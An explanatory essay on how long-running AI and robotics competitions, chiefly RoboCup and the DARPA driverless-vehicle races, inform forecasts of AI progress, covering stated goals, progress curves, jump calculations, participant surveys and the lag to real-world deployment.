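# What long-running grand challenge competitions reveal about forecasting AI progress

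## The five competitions and the forecasting questions they raise

A grand challenge is a public contest or stated goal that organisers set to pull a research field towards a hard achievement that outsiders can check. *Academic Competitions* (Escalante and Kruchinina) begins its history with the Longitude Act of 1714, under which the British crown offered a fortune for a way of finding longitude to within half a degree. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the practice in the 1990s, and nearly every branch of the field now has a contest. Five of these contests have records long enough to compare with what people expected. They cover robot football, driverless vehicles, image recognition, protein structure and the board game Go.

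Forecasters trying to predict how soon AI systems will manage a new task have little evidence beyond how quickly AI systems managed earlier ones. Contests are among the few cases where someone wrote down the goal beforehand and then recorded the results.

In 1997, roboticists founded RoboCup, a yearly football tournament for autonomous robots. Its first eleven-a-side match between humanoid teams took place in July 2026, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026).

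DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran races for driverless vehicles through the desert in 2004 and 2005 and through mock city traffic in 2007. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, ImageNet for short, ran from 2010 to 2017. Entrants wrote programs that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories.

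In CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, research groups predict the shapes of proteins whose measured structures are still unpublished, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results (CASP, *13th Community Wide Experiment*). According to the timetable in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment*, the latest round closed to predictions on 31 August 2026, and a conference will follow in December.

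Computer Go had no single central contest. Programs played people at a handicap (a head start in stones for the weaker side), and from the mid-1980s to 2000 a Taiwanese foundation offered the Ing Prize for a program that could beat a professional on even terms. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one (Cohn, *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*).

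| Contest | Start | Stated goal | Deadline | Measure | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCup | 1997 | Autonomous humanoid robots beat the World Cup winners under FIFA rules | Mid-century, usually given as 2050 | Results of matches between robot teams | Running; first 11-a-side humanoid match in July |
| DARPA challenges | 2004 | In the first race, drive 142 miles of desert in under ten hours | None beyond the day of the race | Distance and time | Over since 2007; driverless taxis in commercial service |
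| ImageNet | 2010 | Classify photographs as accurately as possible; no target score | None | Error rate on a fixed set of images | Over since 2017 |
| CASP | 1994 | Assess what structure modelling can and cannot do; no target score | None | Agreement between predicted and measured structures | 17th round, conference in December |
| Computer Go | Mid-1980s (Ing Prize) | Beat a professional without a handicap | 2000 | Wins, and the handicap a program needs | Goal reached, after the prize had lapsed |

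### Aspirations, prize rules and predictions

The goals in the table include aspirations, prize rules and predictions, and a missed date means something different for each. An aspiration is meant to attract effort, while a prize rule lets a referee decide whom to pay. A prediction is a claim about the future, so it is wrong if the predicted event does not happen.

RoboCup's date is an aspiration. The founders conceded in RoboCup's *Objective* that the goal "may sound overly ambitious", but argued that it was important to set and pursue it. Peter Stone, who has worked on robot football since the 1990s, recalls in Sony AI's *RoboCup and Its Role in the History and Future of AI* that the league was meant "to inspire AI research" after machines had beaten the best humans at chess.

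The organisers have nonetheless defended the date as if it were a forecast. On RoboCup's *Media* page, they justify the projection by listing pairs of dated milestones: the Wright brothers' flight and the Moon landing, the early computer ENIAC and the chess machine Deep Blue, and the structure of DNA and the human genome sequence. They conclude that "50 years is enough". This is weak evidence, because every pair is a success picked with hindsight, and the Moon landing came 66 years after the Wrights' flight by the page's own dates. The pairs also have no bearing on how fast robot footballers improve, and in 1997 nobody had a rate of improvement to extrapolate.

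The robots could therefore lose in 2050 without proving any real forecast wrong. It is fairer to judge the goal by how much research it drew and how many of its subgoals were met. RoboCup's founders are also free to reword the goal, whereas a forecaster who reworded a prediction would be unfairly changing the standard for judging it. Manuela Veloso, one of the founders, describes in Robohub's *A history of RoboCup with Manuela Veloso* (2026) an attempt in the early 2000s to restate the goal as robots playing alongside people.

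In DARPA's first race, $1 million would go to the team whose vehicle covered 142 miles of desert in the best time under ten hours, according to the agency's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004). That required an average speed of just over 14 miles an hour, slightly below the 15 to 20 that DARPA considered militarily relevant. The rule did not imply a year in which a team would win. The report also quotes a goal set by Congress, that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. Winning the prize and meeting that goal were separate outcomes, even though DARPA chose a prize partly because the Congressional timetable was so tight. The armed forces could have missed their target however many teams finished the course.

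Cohn relays five principles for prizes from the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, including that the target should be beyond the current state of the art but not impossibly far beyond it. An organiser who follows that advice has roughly guessed that the target is within reach, and we can compare that guess with the outcome.

Proper predictions come with a date or a probability, and with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. The contests' own documents contain few such predictions. CASP's *12th Community Wide Experiment* promises an objective assessment of current "abilities and inabilities" in modelling proteins, but names no target level or year. ImageNet had no target score either. For contests like these, expectations have to come from what experts said at the time, which was often vague. According to Cohn, the common view before AlphaGo was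 that computers were a long way from playing Go well, which is hard to score because it has no date.

### Three questions for every contest

1. Did the field reach the goal when its date, or its experts, implied?
2. Did the progress curve give warning? In other words, would somebody who had plotted the results, and knew nothing of what came next, have expected the breakthrough at roughly the time it arrived?
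3. Did reaching the goal mean what people had expected it to mean?

The answers can differ, as they did in a smaller contest that Cohn describes, the Winograd Schema Challenge. It uses pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes whom a pronoun refers to. In one pair, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it. The designers believed that a program would need general knowledge of the world to work out who "they" were. At a 2016 competition, no entrant did well enough in a preliminary round to reach the schemas. A few years later the best language models answered about 90% of a standard set correctly, which surprised the designers. Nothing in the 2016 result had pointed to such a rise. The high score did not settle whether the programs had common sense, and researchers who reviewed it asked for new and more probing tests.

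Driving also raises the question of what a competition result means, because finishing the race did not mean that driverless cars would soon fill the streets. Five vehicles completed the desert course in 2005, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*. Waymo's busiest month in California came 21 years later, with about 1.53 million driverless rides, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

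### Progress curves and jumps

Suppose that an archive tests programs every year on old handwriting and scores them by the percentage of words they transcribe correctly. The best program scores 40% in 2001, 42% in 2002, 44% in 2003 and 46% in 2004. These scores plotted against time form the *progress curve*. An *extrapolation* extends the curve at its past rate, here two points a year, which gives a score of 80% in 2021. A straight line can only fit a percentage score for a limited time, because the score can't exceed 100%, which this line reaches in 2031.

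If the best score then stays at 46% in 2005, 2006 and 2007, the contest is in a *stall*, meaning several rounds with little or no measured progress. *Saturation* looks just as flat on a chart but happens near the maximum score. If the leading programs score 98.7%, 98.8% and 98.9%, and one word in a hundred in the answer key is wrong, the test can no longer separate them. CASP may have had both in 2024. Its organisers described a "performance plateau" in some key areas in their call for the 2026 round, while *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the prediction of single-domain folds nearly solved, because at least one entrant got each fold right.

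The *human baseline* is the human score a system is compared with, together with the people who produced that score. On the archive's test, volunteers given ten seconds a word might score 85%, and trained palaeographers given an afternoon might score 97%. A program that scores 90% would therefore beat the human baseline if the archive had tested the volunteers, but not if it had tested the palaeographers.

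A *leading indicator* is a secondary measurement that improves before the headline result does. Suppose the archive also scores whole lines of forty letters and gives credit only when every letter is right. If errors are independent, a program that reads 80% of letters correctly will get about one line in 7,500 right. At 90% of letters it gets 1.5% of lines, and at 99% it gets 67%. Somebody who watches only the line score will see almost no progress for a long time and then a leap, which they could have anticipated by tracking the steady rise in letter accuracy.

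To compare sudden advances across contests that use different units, it helps to express them in years. The formula comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, part of a project that looked for sudden advances in the history of technology:

**jump in years = (latest improvement ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years elapsed**

In an example from AI Impacts, a quantity growing by 2 units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts considers a jump substantial at ten years and large at a hundred.

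The years since the last improvement are subtracted because progress is sometimes merely late. Suppose the archive's contest ends its stall in 2008 with a score of 54%. The eight-point gain equals four years of progress at the old rate of two points a year, and four years have passed since the last improvement, so the jump is zero. With a score of 76%, the jump would be 30 ÷ 2 − 4, or 11 years.

The formula is less exact than it looks, because its result depends on which earlier rounds count as the trend. A forecaster who included the flat rounds and measured from 2007 would put the earlier rate at one point a year and get 30 ÷ 1 − 1, or 29 years, for the same score of 76%. If the record is entirely flat, the rate is zero and the formula gives no answer. AI Impacts' researchers used judgement to choose the period and shape of each trend, straight or exponential, and did not measure jumps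 at points with fewer than two predecessors. ImageNet's breakthrough only just qualifies, because it came in the third round.

### What contests are good for, and where they mislead

Most published results about AI systems come from the people who built them. In a contest, as Cohn points out, somebody else sets the test, and the rules are public before anyone enters. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011), in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research*, value contests for making failures public too, since researchers seldom publish what went wrong. CASP also has judges who do not compete, and in its 2016 round nearly 100 groups submitted more than 50,000 models of 82 targets. Above all, contests repeat, which is necessary for plotting progress over time. Bayer, Damianos and Strong, in *A Summary of Previous Grand Challenge Proposals for Cognitive Systems*, praised DARPA's desert race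 as a "measurable test" that showed researchers how much they had accomplished.

However, the measure often changes. RoboCup's technical committees review the rules every year, and Anderson and colleagues note that organisers have over time removed the walls that kept robots on the pitch and the markers that helped them work out where they were. Cohn considers this sort of tightening part of running a competition well, because tasks should stretch the best systems but still let them partly succeed. This makes sense for research, but it makes forecasting harder because a score that organisers keep in the middle of the range will look flat however fast the field progresses. Football matches also only rank the two sides. B-Human's 4–0 win over HTWK Robots in the 2026 eleven-a-side match doesn't show how either team would fare against people.

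Entrants also adapt to a contest's rules. Anderson and colleagues describe a RoboCup league for small wheeled robots in which success came to depend on special kicking and dribbling devices with no equivalent in human football. They doubted that anyone would ever ban the devices, because the teams had invested in them and had a say in the rules. Progress that relies on such devices may be of little use outside the contest.

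When only a few teams enter a competition, the year's best result depends heavily on which teams they are, so results fluctuate from year to year. UT Austin (2026), whose team came fourth in this year's humanoid tournament, reports that the number of teams rose from four in 2025 to 22 in 2026, after RoboCup merged two leagues and many teams adopted the same ready-made robot.

The five contests are also a selected sample, because people remember them partly for the surprises in which some of them ended. AI Impacts similarly warns that the cases it found in its search for sudden advances are "heavily skewed" towards large ones.

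## RoboCup: a goal set for 2050

The founders' goal, as Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues quote it in *Humanoid Robots in Soccer* (2015), is for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the reigning World Cup winners under FIFA's official rules "by the middle of the 21st century". The goal specifies the opponent and the rules, but not how tall, heavy or strong the robots may be. In a footnote to their *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022), the organisers of RoboCup's Humanoid League accept that FIFA's rules will need changes, at least to limit the robots' size. Until that limit is set, a robot team could win the match without it being clear that the goal had been met.

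### The timetable of 2014

In the first humanoid competition, in 2002, robots balanced on one leg and took penalties but played no matches. Many needed a remote control or a cable because they could not carry enough computing and battery power. Small robots began to play two a side in 2005, three a side in 2008 and four a side in 2014.

In 2013, according to Gerndt and colleagues, RoboCup's trustees told every league that its progress had been merely incremental and that it should aim at the 2050 goal. The Humanoid League responded by raising the height limit for its smallest class from 60 to 90 cm and more than doubling the area of that class's field, to 9 by 6 m.

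A year later, the RoboCup Humanoid League published its *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014), a timetable with large changes every five years. Each step set a minimum robot height, a field length, a maximum number of players and the length of a half. Each also included technical challenges, such as running in 2020, jumping and heading in 2025, outrunning the president of RoboCup in 2030 and outrunning an Olympic champion in 2040. These were plans rather than forecasts, because the league could lengthen the field whenever it liked. The timetable still implied a rate of improvement, since a longer field is only useful if the robots can cover it.

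| Year | Minimum height | Field length | Players | Half | Other plans | Record up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 cm | 10 m | 4 | 10 min | Artificial grass, no colour-coded goals | Artificial grass and white goals arrived on time; small robots stayed on 9 m |
| 2020 | 60 cm | 20 m | 6 | 20 min | One class for all sizes | In 2019, small robots played four a side on 9 m and adult-size robots two a side on 14 m |
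| 2025 | 80 cm | 30 m | 6 | 25 min | | Adult-size robots played three a side in 2025; regular fields of 9 to 14 m expected for RoboCup 2026 |
| 2030 | 100 cm | 50 m | 8 | 30 min | Competitive games against amateur humans | A human team beat the champion robots in 2025 |
| 2035 | 120 cm | 70 m | 8 | 35 min | Games against junior champion teams | Not due |
| 2040 | 140 cm | 90–120 m | 11 | 45 min | Full FIFA rules, outdoors, every game against humans | One 11-a-side match between robots about 95 cm tall, July 2026 |

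The league missed most of the step for 2025. For 2026 it merged with the Standard Platform League, in which all teams had programmed the same model of robot. The RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Newsletter #2* gives the merged league's new field lengths as 9 m for small robots, 9 to 14 m for middle-sized ones and 14 to 22 m for large ones. The largest field was unlikely to appear at that summer's RoboCup, according to the league's *HSL Rules Draft Update* of January 2026. That would leave 14 m as the longest field, slightly less than half the planned length.

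The 2026 rules allowed up to seven small robots a side, closer to the eleven in human soccer, but in most games either team could insist on a smaller line-up. According to B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026), most matches at that year's events were three a side and some five a side. Adult-size teams had only recently grown from two robots to three, as RoboCup trustee Alessandra Rossi recounts in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026).

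The league also dropped the rising minimum height. The 2026 rules set maximum heights of 110, 125 and 190 cm for the three divisions, and the smallest division still allowed the NAO, which is just under 60 cm tall. The timetable had called for 25-minute halves, but DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026) reports halves of 10 and 15 minutes for two competitions in August 2026.

The pandemic explains part of the delay, since RoboCup held no in-person tournament in 2020 or 2021. But the league was already behind in 2019, when its longest field measured 14 m and the plan for the following year was 20 m.

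### The first eleven-a-side match

In July 2026 the league reached the number of players planned for 2040, though only in a demonstration after the official competition. B-Human, from Bremen, and the HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, each fielded eleven K1 robots made by the Beijing company Booster Robotics.

Accounts of the match leave its scale unclear. DFKI, the research institute that runs B-Human with the University of Bremen, reports in *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) that it lasted one half, on a "significantly larger field". Electronics For You's *RoboCup Advances Autonomous Robot Football* (2026) reports that it lasted 45 minutes, on a field scaled to the robots. Both are right if the half lasted 45 minutes. Neither gives the field's dimensions, but the field was probably far smaller than a human pitch. In August, DFKI described the 22 by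 14 m fields in Beijing as significantly larger than those at previous RoboCup tournaments, although that comparison may leave out the demonstration match. The league's 2022 roadmap ends with a pitch of 105 by 70 m, about 24 times the area of the Beijing fields.

There is also disagreement about the robots' size. RoboCup announced that two "full-sized humanoid robot teams" had never played each other before. This is true if "full-sized" means eleven players per team, but doubtful if it describes the robots themselves. The K1 is about 95 cm tall and weighs 19.5 kg, according to Electronics For You; HTWK Leipzig's *Robot football* (2026) rounds this to one metre and 20 kg. The K1 competes in the Middle Division, which the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League places between small and "full-size platforms". Only the Large Division is meant for robots of adult human proportions. By the standards of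 the 2014 timetable, the K1 was tall enough for 2025, slightly too short for 2030 and about 45 cm too short for 2040.

An eleven-a-side match also requires 22 working robots, and the Humanoid League had said in its 2022 roadmap that building eleven per team was too expensive. HTWK Leipzig mentions taking only four Booster robots to South Korea, so most of its eleven must have come from elsewhere. B-Human did have to replace its software for assigning positions, which was too slow to place ten outfield players in real time. But the supply of identical robots probably mattered at least as much as any advance in how they played.

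*넘어져도 일어나 '슛'…'월드컵 챔피언' 꿈 키우는 로봇들* (연, 2026), a Korean newspaper report from the venue, describes slow movements and frequent falls in the regular matches, though many robots got up by themselves. Some missed the referee's signal to start or failed to notice the ball, and people had to free goalkeepers tangled in the net. The middle-sized robots were the most agile. UT Austin, which played in the Large Division, found that its robots kept trying to pass free kicks to teammates who were not on the field.

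### Thresholds instead of dates

The Humanoid League's technical committee had drafted a replacement for the timetable in 2019, before the pandemic, and updated it in 2022. According to the draft, critics had objected to a long-term schedule for research "mainly guided by breakthrough rather than by linear development". Some of the planned changes had also proved impractical. For example, the league had meant to abolish its smallest class in 2020, but in 2019 that class still attracted more applications than the two larger classes combined.

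The draft therefore ties changes in the rules to measured performance. An *event-triggered threshold* of this kind has no date, and the change follows once the robots reach a set level. (Some AI developers tie safety precautions to measured capabilities in a similar way.) Before the league enlarges a field, robots should be able to cross the current one in 20 seconds and to kick the ball across half of it:

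**required speed = field length ÷ 20 seconds**

On a 9 m field, this gives a speed of 0.45 m/s and a kick of 4.5 m. On a 65 m field, it gives 3.25 m/s, roughly the pace of a recreational runner, and a kick of 32.5 m. The steps for adult-size robots follow.

| Current field | Speed required | Kick required | Next field | Players a side on the next field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 9 m | 0.7 m/s | 7 m | 21 × 14 m | 3 |
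| 21 × 14 m | 1.05 m/s | 10.5 m | 32 × 21 m | 4 |
| 32 × 21 m | 1.6 m/s | 16 m | 43 × 32 m | 6 |
| 43 × 32 m | 2.15 m/s | 21.5 m | 65 × 43 m | 8 |
| 65 × 43 m | 3.25 m/s | 32.5 m | 105 × 70 m | 11 |

The committee defines peak speed by the greatest distance a robot covers in five seconds, so a robot can meet the last step by covering just over 16 m, without running the length of the field.

At least three teams must meet the conditions, to keep the competition viable. Suppose the four fastest teams on a 9 m field reach 0.60, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.40 m/s, and all of them kick far enough. Only two teams are above 0.45 m/s, so nothing would change, even if the fastest team doubled its speed. If the third team improves to 0.46 m/s, the league can move to a 14 m field with six players a side. It must announce the change at least 20 months before the competition, to give teams and local organisers time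 to prepare.

A similar rule governs the length of play. Before the league lengthens a half, robots must on average play for at least 50% of its current length without help from their human handlers. The step from 10-minute to 15-minute halves requires five minutes of unaided play, and the last step, from 30 to 45 minutes, requires 15. The committee could not agree on a condition for moving the games outdoors.

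This arrangement suits the teams better than a timetable, but a forecaster learns less from it. The old roadmap had dates, so anyone could see in 2025 that the league was behind, which is impossible with undated thresholds. The size of the field also lags behind progress, because it depends on the third-best team and changes only after a long notice period. To spot a sudden advance, a forecaster would need the speeds and kicking distances themselves. The committee proposed extracting these from videos and match logs, and warned that this would take considerable programming and human checking.

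The order of events also differed from the draft. Under the draft, small robots would move from four players a side to six, then eight, then eleven on a 32 m field. In 2026 two teams went straight to eleven for one demonstration, while three a side remained common in regular play. Rossi said in January 2026 that the merged league would develop a new roadmap.

### What participants expected

*Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* (Paetzel-Prüsmann, Rossi and Keijsers, 2023) reports a survey of 39 people involved in RoboCup, who had an average of nine and a half years' experience with it. Their median estimate for the first full match between humanoid robots and humans was 2040. The answers ranged from 2025 to 2100, apart from two dates in the past and one answer of 9999, which the researchers took to mean never.

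Most participants did not expect their own community to reach its goal on time. For a match in 2050, 27 expected the humans to win, eight expected the robots to win and four expected a draw. Those who backed the humans predicted a median margin of five goals, and 14 of the 39 participants thought the robots would not score at all.

The survey gives only a rough idea of how confident they were. They gave a score rather than a probability, so a participant who thought the robots had a 45% chance counts the same as one who thought they had a 1% chance. The sample was also small and consisted of people who chose to answer a message on RoboCup's mailing lists, 17 of them students. The median of 2040 may not be an independent estimate, because the 2014 timetable had already set that year for playing every game against humans.

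The participants also ranked 12 areas of research by how hard it would be to reach the level needed for 2050. They put locomotion first, followed by robustness and decision-making, and placed computer vision eleventh. They also mentioned locomotion more often than any other challenge when they answered in their own words.

### Ready-made robots

Three years later, most leading teams were buying robots that could already walk, according to The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026). Booster Robotics (2026) says 38 of the 59 humanoid teams, or 64%, used its robots. Electronics For You puts the share above 70%. In 2025, only five teams used Chinese-made robots, according to Xinhua's *'2026 세계로보컵' 인천서 폐막...中 칭화대 훠선팀, 대회 2연패 달성* (2026).

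The HTWK Robots had competed with the NAO for more than 15 years when they began working with Booster's robots in April 2025. That July they won the final of the smallest humanoid class 11–0 (HTWK Leipzig, 2025). Jens Wagner, one of the team's supervisors, said in 2026 that recent months had brought several years' worth of progress. He was thanking Booster at the time and may have been generous, but winning the title after three months suggests that the new robots made a large difference.

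The software for walking also changed. Teams used to program their robots' movements by hand, but many now use reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly tries a movement in simulation and gradually adopts whatever earns the most reward. B-Human (2026) built its walking software on a learning project that Booster had released publicly.

Every team in the Middle Division used the same robot model, but B-Human won all eight of its games there, by an average score of 9.2 to 0.4. DFKI attributes the advantage to B-Human's own software for running, shooting and standing up, whereas many opponents used the manufacturer's movements. Locomotion therefore still decided matches, even though every team could buy a robot with a basic version of it.

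This also means that the survey's ranking was at least partly right. The participants had ranked the difficulty of moving well enough for a match against world champions, and the robots of 2026 are nowhere near that. But a forecaster could not use the ranking to predict how quickly robots would improve or who would work on the problem. A problem can rank as the most difficult because it is hard for a university team with a small budget, and progress can still be fast once a company with engineers and a factory takes it up.

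An older expectation from within the league shows the same weakness. In the 2022 roadmap, the committee wrote that the league's robots could not run and that it was hard to see how they ever would, because landing would damage their gearboxes. That was a reasonable judgement about the motors most teams then used, but it would have misled anyone who read it as a forecast for the league, because the teams replaced the robots. By January 2026, Rossi described some of the new ones as walking quickly enough to be "almost to the point of running".

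Gerndt and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a generation of robots takes three to five years to develop, which left time for seven to twelve generations before 2050. Teams that buy their robots do not have to wait until they have developed the next generation themselves.

The teams had already seen one such shift. The Korean company Robotis released a small humanoid, the DARwIn-OP, in 2011, and by 2014 half of the applicants to the smallest class used it or based their robot on it. That same year, a University of Pennsylvania team won the adult-size competition with a modified version of a robot that Robotis had developed for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots. A forecaster in 2023 could have considered what would happen if a company sold a much better robot, but probably couldn't have predicted when one would.

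RoboCup's own records can also miss progress elsewhere. The Next Web mentions that humanoids have beaten a human half-marathon record. The men's and women's world records are both under 65 minutes, so beating either requires an average speed above 5.4 m/s, well over the 3.25 m/s in the league's last threshold. Speed in a straight line is therefore no longer the obstacle it appeared to be in 2022. A road race is weaker evidence about football, because it does not test whether a robot can stop, turn, kick or get up after a collision.

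### What the 2050 goal can tell a forecaster in 2026

RoboCup has no measure of progress that can be reliably extrapolated to 2050. The closest is field length, but it gives unreliable forecasts. The longest humanoid field measured 9 m in 2014, and the organisers expected a maximum of 14 m for regular matches at RoboCup 2026. At that rate, the field would reach the 90 m minimum planned for 2040 in about 2208. Using the 22 m fields at a tournament in Beijing seven weeks later gives 2089 instead. The forecasts differ by more than a century because field length depends on committee decisions and the space in exhibition halls as well as on the robots.

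The current gap to human players doesn't mean the robots will fail either. The teams have 24 years left, and a single change of supplier altered the league within about a year. But that change improved robots that had been very weak footballers, and its speed is weak evidence of how long it will take to close the remaining gap. The best-informed people surveyed leaned towards a human win, but they answered before the new robots arrived. Repeating the survey would show whether the events of 2025 and 2026 changed their minds.

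The intermediate steps are more informative than the final date. The 2014 timetable scheduled competitive games against amateurs for 2030, on a 50 m field with eight players a side. The league has moved away from the timetable but could still hold such a match. Rossi, who played for the human team that beat the champion robots in 2025, found the robots "surprisingly fast" but gave no score. If RoboCup played a similar human team every year and published the results, it would have a human baseline, which matches between robots cannot provide.

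Safety concerns may delay those games however skilled the robots become. In 2018, the notes of the RoboCup Humanoid League's *Roadmap Discussion* recorded that playing against a person was still too dangerous. The Large Division now admits robots of up to 80 kg, and The Next Web reports that robots with a powerful kick have already hurt bystanders at other events. If organisers postponed matches against people for that reason, progress would appear to stall even while the robots were improving.

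## The DARPA challenges: prizes with a finish line

Unlike RoboCup, DARPA's races had a course of known length and a time limit, so anyone could see how far each vehicle got and whether its team had won.

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | 7.4 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, four of them within ten hours | 6 hours 53 minutes |
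| November 2007 | About 60 miles of mock city streets, with traffic | 11 | 6 | Just over 4 hours |

### Seven miles, then 132

For the 2004 race, DARPA chose 25 of 106 applicants for a qualifying event on a 1.4-mile obstacle course. Of the 21 teams that came, eight finished the course, but DARPA let 15 into the final. Two withdrew before the start and four got no further than the starting area. Among the others, according to DARPA, one vehicle flipped over at its first right-angled turn, another got tangled in wire, and a third got stuck on a steep hill because it used too little throttle. Sandstorm, a converted military Humvee entered by Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, went furthest. Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come* reports that it took a hairpin bend six inches wrong and ran aground when its outside tyres left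 the road.

Journalists disagreed about whether the first race was a success. Popular Science titled its article *DARPA’s Debacle in the Desert* (2004), while Scientific American called the race "a resounding success" because it had drawn more than 100 teams to a very demanding task. DARPA (2006) quotes Scientific American's assessment in its report to Congress on the second race.

The second race took place 19 months after the first, with 195 applicants, 160 of them new. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours 53 minutes, at an average of 19.1 miles an hour. Sandstorm came second, about 11 minutes slower, and two more vehicles finished within ten hours. The fifth finisher, a large truck called TerraMax, needed almost 13 hours of driving. DARPA stopped it in the desert overnight, starting at sunset, to protect the crew following it. All but one of the 23 vehicles drove farther than any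 vehicle had in 2004.

The main technical change was in the software. RoboCup's recent advance came with new robots, but here the same Humvee went 7.4 miles in one race and 132 in the next. DARPA concluded that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically able to finish, and that the contest had been "in large measure a software race". The Stanford team had assumed this from the start. It fitted an ordinary Volkswagen off-roader with five laser range finders, a camera, radar and six computers. Its software turned the sensor readings into a map of drivable ground and used the map to set the car's direction and speed. DARPA credited the learning-based approach, in which teams repeatedly exposed their software to terrain until it could tell passable from impassable ground by its sensor readings.

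Stanford's team formed in July 2004 and tested its first complete system that December, and its vehicle drove many hundreds of miles autonomously before the race. DARPA had also doubled the prize to $2 million and shortened the course by ten miles. The shorter course explains very little of the improvement, since no vehicle in 2004 came within 130 miles of the finish.

### What "nobody finished" concealed

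The distances in DARPA's results are more informative than the number of finishers. In 2004, 13 vehicles attempted the course and all of them failed, after covering about 29 miles in total, or 2.2 miles per failure. In 2005, 23 vehicles covered about 1,112 miles and 18 of them failed, or 62 miles per failure, a 28-fold improvement.

Such an improvement can stay invisible in the number of finishers, for the same reason that better letter accuracy hardly showed in the handwriting archive's line scores. If a vehicle is equally likely to fail on every mile, then:

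**chance of finishing = e^(−course length ÷ average miles per failure)**

| Average miles per failure | Chance of finishing 132 miles |
|---|---|
| 7.5 | 1 in 44 million |
| 15 | 1 in 6,600 |
| 30 | 1.2% |
| 60 | 11% |
| 120 | 33% |
| 240 | 58% |

The model is only approximate, because vehicles differ and some miles are harder than others. For 23 vehicles at 62 miles per failure, it predicts about three finishers, and there were five.

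However, nobody could have used miles per failure in 2004 to forecast the 2005 result, because a single race gives no rate of improvement to extrapolate. The 2004 vehicles were a long way from finishing, but the result did not show how quickly teams could close the gap once the remaining problem was mostly software, which they could revise and test every day.

Better evidence came from DARPA's selection trials for the second race. In May 2005, its staff visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs over a 200-metre course. The qualifying event just before the race used a 2.5-mile course with a tunnel that blocked GPS signals. Of the 43 vehicles, 23 completed at least one run and five completed all three. The first vehicle to try the course completed it, which DARPA took as a sign that the field had advanced greatly since 2004.

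DARPA found afterwards that results in both sets of trials correlated well with results in the race. This shows that the trials were good at predicting which teams would do best, but not that they could predict whether any vehicle would last 132 miles, over 50 times the length of the qualifying course. The president of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, wrote in *Robots in the Desert* (Communications of the ACM) that the number of teams that did well had surprised him, given the previous year's results.

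### From a mock city to driverless taxis

In the 2007 Urban Challenge, vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars in a staged city in Victorville, California. Tartan Racing, a team led by Carnegie Mellon, won the $2 million first prize, which DARPA awarded for both speed and compliance with California's driving rules (DARPA, 2014).

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 with engineers from the leading DARPA teams. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, almost 13 years after Tartan Racing's win. In its record month in California, in 2026, Waymo gave roughly one ride for every 25 residents.

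The lag therefore depends on what counts as arrival. The first public service took 13 years and a service in 14 cities took 19, and most Americans still cannot order a driverless taxi. About a decade after the Urban Challenge, Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting Innovation* described the industry as sprinting towards an era in which the occasional human driver would turn heads, which has not happened yet.

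The races left out much of what a taxi company has to deal with. They took place in dry desert country over a day or two, so they hardly tested rain, snow or fog. In the 2005 race, DARPA closed the area around the route to teams in advance, set a speed for each section, and had a crew with an emergency stop follow each vehicle. DARPA ranked finishers by time regardless of what their vehicles cost, whereas a taxi company has to recover that cost in fares.

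Proof of safety was much further off. Traffic in the United States kills a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle's rate of fatal crashes is below a given level, a company needs roughly this many miles without one:

**miles needed = 3 ÷ rate of fatal crashes per mile**

Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle fails less than once in 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a failure. The vehicles in the 2005 race drove 1,112 miles combined, and 18 of them failed along the way. Those miles could show that an autonomous vehicle could cross a desert, but they provided almost no evidence about whether it was safer than a human driver. Rare hazards raise the same difficulty, because one that appears once in a million miles will probably never appear in a race.

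DARPA acknowledged this limit after the 2005 race, writing that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge". The contest results cannot show how the 13 years were divided among safety, cost and regulation.

### A third of ground combat vehicles by 2015

The race was also supposed to help the armed forces meet their goal for unmanned vehicles. Congress set that goal in *H.R. 5408*, which became law in October 2000, according to the *Bill Summary & Status for the 106th Congress*. Congress asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" so that a third of operational ground combat vehicles would be unmanned by 2015. It set a similar goal for deep-strike aircraft, with a deadline of 2010.

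Two definitions in the bill make the goal narrower than it sounds. Remotely controlled vehicles counted as unmanned, so the vehicles did not have to drive themselves. "Operational ground combat vehicles" meant only those that the Army acquired through its Future Combat System, a programme to equip its future force. DARPA quoted the goal to Congress without these definitions, and Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) broadened it further, to a third of "all its ground vehicles".

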